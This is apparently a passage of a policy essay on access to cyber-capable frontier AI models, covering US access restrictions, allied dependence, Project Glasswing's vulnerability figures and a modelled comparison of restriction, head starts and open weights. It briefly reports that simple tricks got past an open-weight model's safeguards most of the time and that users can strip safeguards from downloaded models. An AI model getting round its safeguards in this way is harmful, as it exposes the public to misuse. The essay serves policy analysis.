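A brief lead could still have lasting value to a spy agency. Governments store encrypted messages they cannot yet read, hoping to decrypt them later. If new mathematics from an AI model broke a widely used type of encryption, a state with a month's lead could read years of stored messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December the NSA called recent discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to encryption.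 But the agency also said, in a joint statement with two other bodies, that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Even if the NSA has the better tool, its rivals also use AI. In November, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

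### Power over countries that depend on the supplier

Even without superintelligence, a state can also gain power over others by supplying them with AI that it can later withhold. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how a state that controls a central point in a network can cut others off and may be able to watch what passes through. China used its power to cut others off in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, and the United States soon had to bargain over them.

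The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government could do something similar with AI, although the resulting shutdown also affected Americans. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two people who said parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

The US directive did not exempt America's closest intelligence partners. On 22 June, the Five Eyes alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months. On that day, the directive still barred citizens of the other four countries from two of the most capable models.

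Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, later said that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from these partners. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the ban covered Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States, and that the government partly relaxed it after "a couple of months". The formal controls lasted 18 days, so the longer period may include the time that foreign partners waited for Mythos 5 after the controls ended, or it may be wrong.

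Trahan wants Australia to have priority access and the allies to share a set of Western software. David Wroe, now at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, wants the United States to build AI infrastructure in other trusted countries. Anthropic is considering Australia as a site for data centres for training AI models. These would give the Australian government some leverage, but not the right to use the models inside them.

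Organisations outside the United States had pressed for access to Mythos since the spring, as Curry reports, and European governments and banks were among those Anthropic invited in June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had another supplier, OpenAI. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published by OpenAI, says the company has given ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland access to its cyber models. ENISA used them to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, all of which now have fixes. A wider review used several frontier models to examine 27 software projects, and the maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

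These benefits make Europe safer, but they also make it more dependent on American suppliers. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month of OpenAI's models, and Ukraine uses the company's Daybreak programme to protect civilian infrastructure during a war. Having a second American supplier protects a European agency from a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic, but the Commerce Department could send OpenAI a letter too. NATO seems aware of part of the problem. The head of its communications agency said it would study its usage to compare competing products, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

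How much power this gives Washington depends on what an ally can switch to. Moving from Mythos 5 to a downloaded GLM-5.2 in June would have set an agency's cyber work back by several months of progress. That would be serious during an attack, but much less serious than losing AI altogether. There is no public sign that Washington asked its allies for anything in return for access, but it had the means to pressure them, whether or not it intended to.

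After the shutdown, officials in many countries discussed "AI sovereignty", by which they mean access that no foreign government can end. Training a domestic model offers the most control, but most countries have far less compute than China. Although France has a developer in Mistral, nearly all the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. A country can also download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines, where neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. The country still relies on a Chinese company to publish the next model, however, has to trust that the current one contains no hidden behaviour, and probably runs it on American-designed chips.

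Each cut-off makes these alternatives more attractive, so the United States would probably lose some of this power by using it. American limits on chip sales gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which is still behind. Allies that turn away from American models would face similar difficulties, and most would probably do it only for the systems they cannot do without.

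## Choosing how widely to grant access

The June directive treated a British security agency and a ransomware gang the same way because both were foreign. A better rule would delay the gang more than the agency. The last step of the test is to find out whether such a rule exists.

Whoever controls a dangerous model has four main options: restrict it permanently, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Governments could also halt the training of more capable models, but they would still have to decide who may use the existing ones.

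### Permanent restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for keeping dangerous AI scarce as well as deterring rival states. They want to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting AI that could help them cause mass deaths, much as governments try to keep uranium and nerve agents from them. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their weights from theft, and safeguards would block dangerous requests to models that the public can use.

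The argument is strongest where one success would be a catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 people want to start an epidemic and that a freely available model would give each of them a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

If a restriction left only ten of them with the model, the chance would fall to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a restriction can be worthwhile even if every intelligence service gets around it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, even if someone uses the model to kill.

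The case for restricting access is weaker for cyberattacks. Victims can often restore their systems, and defenders need much the same abilities as attackers, so keeping a model from both hinders defenders every day.

### Using the delay to prepare

Restrictions also get harder to maintain. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that controls cannot last long, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce permanently would eventually have to police ordinary computers. Toner would rather use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as a buffer in which to prepare.

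Open-weight models usually trail the most capable models by four to eight months, which is long enough to fix a web browser but far too short to replace the old computers in every hospital or build vaccine factories. If the lag is similar in biology, preparation for an AI-assisted epidemic has to start before any model can help cause one.

Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview. On 2 June the company said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, was available to download that August.

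The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the money and attention now going into access controls should instead go into patching faster, strengthening systems and detecting intruders by their behaviour. It notes that the Trump administration tightened its control over Mythos while proposing to cut $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget.

Restriction and preparation don't compete for money as directly as this suggests. Anthropic's partner list cost the government very little, and CISA's budget might have been cut anyway. The essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so its disagreement with Toner is fairly small. Its main concern is that temporary controls will last, and that a few companies and agencies will get used to deciding who may use AI.

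### Private gatekeepers

Critics of private gatekeeping have good reason to distrust the companies that draw up the lists. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards against distillation switched some users to the weaker Opus 4.8 without notice. According to the Stimson Center, AI researchers complained that this held back open-source research, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. Blocking distillation slows attackers who want to copy the model, but it also slows Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders could not tell which purpose mattered more to Anthropic.

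Commey explains why a developer may restrict a model more than the public interest requires. Controlled access brings in subscriptions, keeps customers dependent and lets the developer collect usage data, whether or not it improves security. When defenders without access fail to fix flaws, other people suffer the harm. However, a company can also have selfish reasons to publish a model's weights, such as undercutting a competitor or setting a technical standard, while others are harmed by any misuse.

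Choosing partners also involves political questions that a company has no mandate to answer. If two governments in a contested country both ask for Mythos to protect the ministries they control, Anthropic has to pick one or refuse both. Since October it has shared some of these decisions with the US government. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic now has three tiers of cyber access, and that it and the government jointly vet members of the least restricted tier, who may test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

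That gives the choice more public authority, but it also gives the executive more influence over who has the best tools, which matters for the risk of a coup. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be better than either a company or the White House acting alone. It would still need staff who could judge applications well and quickly enough not to use up the head start.

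### Whom a restriction delays

In Commey's model, restricting access favours sophisticated adversaries over ordinary defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. With the model's illustrative rates and a discount rate $\rho$ of 0.35, the adversaries' advantage is only about ten weeks.

This result alone does not favour release, because a release also helps people who would never have found a substitute. Measured against the 2.86 discounted years of someone who has the model from the first day, the gain from immediate release is as follows (rounded figures):

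| Group | Time with the capability under restriction | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 2.09 years | 0.77 years |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.90 years | 0.95 years |
| Opportunistic offenders who never find a substitute | 0 | 2.86 years |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, but opportunists gain three times as much as defenders.

Commey combines these effects in a simple version of the model, in which damage rises in proportion to capability. Let $D$ be the damage that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. If they find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda_S$, a restriction prevents only part of it:

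$$D\,\frac{\rho}{\lambda_S+\rho}.$$

Let $N$ be the net benefit of release apart from its effect on those adversaries. It includes better defence and ordinary uses, minus misuse by opportunists and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Release is better if $N$ is larger than the damage that a restriction would prevent. Rearranging gives the adversary rate above which release wins:

$$\lambda_S^*=\rho\left(\frac{D}{N}-1\right).$$

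If $D$ is 100 and $N$ is 20, the threshold is 1.4 a year, so restriction is better than release only if adversaries take more than about eight and a half months on average to find a substitute. If misuse by opportunists makes $N$ zero or negative, restriction is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. If $N$ is more than 100, release is always better.

An average wait of four to eight months corresponds to a rate of 1.5 to 3 a year. At the same discount rate, a restriction would prevent only about 10% to 19% of the damage by sophisticated adversaries. The formula probably undervalues delay in cybersecurity because it spreads the damage over several years. If a new model is most dangerous in its first six months, before anyone has patched the flaws it can find, a six-month delay prevents much more.

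Withholding a model from a state that already has an adequate one does not reduce that state's capability, though it may still deprive defenders of a tool. So a government that restricts a model to weaken China, for example, first has to show that China lacks an equivalent for the relevant task.

### The chance that a head start works

A head start is useful only if defenders finish installing their protection in time. They have to do it before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders deploy at a rate of $\mu$ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda$ and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of success is

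$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish first if they had unlimited time. The bracket is the chance that either side finishes before the head start ends.

With a deployment rate of 2.5, an adversary rate of 2 and a head start of three months, the fraction is $2.5/4.5$, or 56%, and the bracket is $1-e^{-1.125}$, or 68%, so the chance of success is about 38%. If the adversary rate is 0.95 and the head start is a year, the fraction is 72% and the bracket is 97%, so the chance is about 70%.

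| Average time to deploy | Average time to a substitute | Head start | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 3 months | 38% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 2.4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 59% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 12 months | 70% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

In the first case, deploying twice as fast helps more than doubling the head start. In the last case, a year-long head start achieves almost nothing because the defenders are so slow. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

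The formula describes one typical defender, but an attacker needs to find only one who is late. It also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, even though outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the best available test of a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month Cloudflare, a partner that runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

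By October, according to CNA, the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July. The number comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that 33 organisations supplied the data and that more than 9,300 patches (equal to about 7% of the reported vulnerabilities) had been released, including those for flaws Anthropic had found itself.

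Outsiders cannot check most of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of publishing details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a reason for some of the secrecy, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. There is independent evidence, though, that flaws in general have become easier to find. Epoch AI studied the vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations disclosed, and considers it almost certain that this change caused part of a recent increase in disclosures.

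The figures for open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, are easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard for its scans of this software, which are separate from the partners' work. A post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list preserves an early set of the dashboard's figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
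| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled from 6% to 12%. By November, Claude models had also flagged 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had checked. Anthropic had said in May that the bottleneck was people's capacity to verify, report and fix flaws, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

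These figures allow a rough estimate of the deployment rate. If the backlog grew steadily, it averaged about 3,000 flaws over 164 days, and maintainers patched 532 in that time. Dividing the patches by the backlog and by the fraction of a year gives

$$\frac{532}{2{,}980\times 0.45}\approx 0.4\text{ a year},$$

which is an average wait of two and a half years. Commey's illustrative value of 2.5 assumes less than five months. With 0.4 in the head-start formula, the 70% chance of success falls to 22% and the 38% chance falls to 8%.

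The estimate is probably too low for serious flaws. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them (14%), compared with 6% of all reported flaws. Some patches also appear without a public notice, so Anthropic may miss them. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched as soon as the maintainer's fix is ready.

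The security company VulnCheck takes a much harsher view. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard, and neither company has clearly explained the difference. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats the lower number as the result of the whole project, but that number leaves out all the partners' repairs to their own code.

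VulnCheck's evidence about the quality of the findings is more damaging. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic's own rate of 94.2% valid findings is compatible with this, because it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix as valid.

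VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, which is the purpose of a head start. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers use, so it has its own interest in the question.

How quickly flaws are fixed seems to depend more on who owns the code than on who has the best model. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Volunteer maintainers with a backlog cannot work that fast. AI can write some of the patches for them, but somebody still has to review each one. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, initially sceptical, found some AI-generated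 patches "pretty good". Paying maintainers might therefore protect a hospital sooner than adding another hundred companies to the access list.

### Open weights, with and without safeguards

Skilled users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Commey argues that safeguards can still be worth including, because they may deter casual offenders who do not know how to remove them or do not bother to. Publishing a model with safeguards is better than publishing it without them if the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct and any other benefits lost. In the illustrative case, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness for defence by 13%.

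The first figure may be too optimistic for current open-weight models. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. This does not directly measure deterrence, since some offenders may not try such tricks, but it suggests that getting past the safeguards takes little effort.

The strongest argument for publishing weights is that people can use a downloaded model when commercial models refuse to help, as Hugging Face's staff found during an attack. A local copy also keeps private data on the user's own computers, and neither its developer nor a foreign government can turn it off. Publishing weights without safeguards makes sense mainly where there is little misuse to prevent or where refusals would interfere with important work.

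Emergency access could provide some of these benefits without a public release. A developer could give identified responders a special mode for one incident and record everything they do with it. Or a hospital group could keep an approved model on its own machines for emergencies. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on commercial services while having such a fallback ready.

### Comparing four policies in a simulation

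Commey also ran a more detailed version of the model, which scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms and treats large gaps between attackers and defenders as disproportionately harmful. A computer chose the best length for the head start, up to two years, after which the developer published the weights with safeguards. Commey then chose a range for each of 13 inputs, such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of deployment, and tried 2,048 combinations of values spread across those ranges.

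| Policy | Score with the illustrative values | Share of settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Head start, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Permanent restriction | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These shares count how often each policy won among the settings Commey selected. They are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely any of those settings is. They also depend on the ranges chosen. Restriction won in 7.7% of settings when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. Safeguarded open weights came first in both cases, but only narrowly with the wide ranges, at 33.4%.

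The amount of opportunistic misuse has a particularly large effect on how often permanent restriction wins. It won in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Faster substitution by sophisticated adversaries had a smaller effect, reducing permanent restriction's share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Whether China or criminals will get the model anyway, which is the subject of public argument, therefore matters less here than the amount of opportunistic misuse by amateurs.

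In 118 of the 642 settings where a head start did best, its advantage was negligible. With the illustrative values, the best head start lasted 1.72 years. That figure is not a recommendation, and it is close to the two-year limit Commey set. It is also several times longer than the lag measured for most open-weight models.

The assumptions partly favour open weights. In every setting, open weights bring larger general benefits than controlled access, though by varying amounts. More importantly, the model puts all controlled access in a single category, so it treats a closed list of 50 companies the same as Fable 5, which anybody can pay to use. It assumes that controlled access reaches 18% as much defensive effort as open weights do. That may be about right for a closed list, but it looks much too low for a product on general sale. Public use through the developer's servers, with safeguards,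 should have its own category, because it reaches far more defenders than a closed list and the developer can still correct or withdraw it, which isn't possible with published weights.

### Halting training

This all assumes somebody has already trained the model. A halt would stop developers from training more capable ones. Its best-known supporters, including the organisation behind *If Anyone Builds It*, mainly fear that humans will lose control of superintelligence. If that happened, it would not matter much who had access. But a halt would also affect who holds the best AI.

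Few organisations could break such a ban secretly, because inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips. China's compute shortage shows that hardware controls can slow training, although chip smuggling and the renting of compute abroad show how much enforcement a ban would need.

Running an existing model is much harder to stop. A gang could rent the processors needed to run Kimi K3, and smaller models run on a home computer. A halt would not delete copies already downloaded. The NSA could keep using Mythos, and a ransomware affiliate could keep using GLM-5.3. Governments would still have to decide who else may use the restricted models.

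The terms of a halt would therefore determine who gained from it. If every developer stopped on the same day, those behind would stay behind, and unequal access could last for years. If only the leading American developers stopped, Chinese developers could catch up, though they would have no new American models to learn from. A third possibility is to forbid models more capable than the current best but let other developers match those, which would make access more equal.

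A halt appeals to defenders because the list of flaws would grow more slowly. Each new model can find flaws that the last one missed. If the most capable models stopped improving, every patch would be lasting progress against the best available attacker. But during a six-month halt, maintainers working at their average pace from May to November would patch only about 600 more of the flaws already reported to them, and clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. A short halt would help only if somebody also paid for the repairs.

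A long halt would also become harder to enforce over time. If training costs halve every year, a $100 million project would cost about $3 million after five years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller projects. Developers could also make existing models more useful with better tools and instructions, without a large training run. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would miss both, but one that covered everything would give inspectors and the governments behind them a great deal of power over ordinary computing.

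### What a decision-maker should measure

For cyber capabilities, the evidence so far favours giving people who can fix software a short head start. Public access through the developer's servers should follow, with safeguards and a quick way for genuine defenders to get an exemption. Publishing the weights of the newest models would help those defenders less, because they can already download a model a few months older, and nobody could undo the release. For help with starting an epidemic, restricting access looks better for as long as it works, because one amateur could be enough to start one.

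Better data could change that judgement. Commey names six quantities that nobody has measured properly, and a government or developer should ask for measurements of all six before claiming that a restriction gains time or that a release protects the public.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time until sophisticated adversaries have a substitute for the specific task | Tests of new open-weight models, plus records of thefts and leaks | If it is very short, a restriction hardly delays them |
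| Time and cost until ordinary defenders can lawfully use one | Surveys of hospitals, councils and small software firms | If it is much longer than for adversaries, a restriction leaves defenders exposed |
| Time from access to installed protection | Dated records of each flaw, from discovery to users' updates | It decides whether a head start can work, and how long it should last |
| Number of attackers whom only a public release would enable, and the harm they would do | Police cases, developers' abuse records and trials with beginners | If it is large, restriction or strong safeguards become more attractive |
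| Extra protection from letting more defenders take part | A comparison of repairs by partners, paying customers and volunteers | If it is small, widening access achieves little |
| How often safeguards block defenders, and how long an exemption takes | Developers' records, checked by an outside auditor | If delays are common, defenders need a faster exemption or a model of their own |

Anthropic and its partners could supply much of the data for the third measurement now, since they know when each organisation received the model and when it fixed each flaw. The fourth is the hardest, because researchers cannot observe the people a restriction deters. They can still give beginners a realistic task in a closed environment and compare the results of those with and without the model.

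A decision on access should also state in advance what would prompt a review. Commey suggests a review whenever a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, users strip out the safeguards, or promised repairs do not arrive. By August 2026, the restriction on Mythos-class models had met at least one of these conditions, because anyone could download GLM-5.3.
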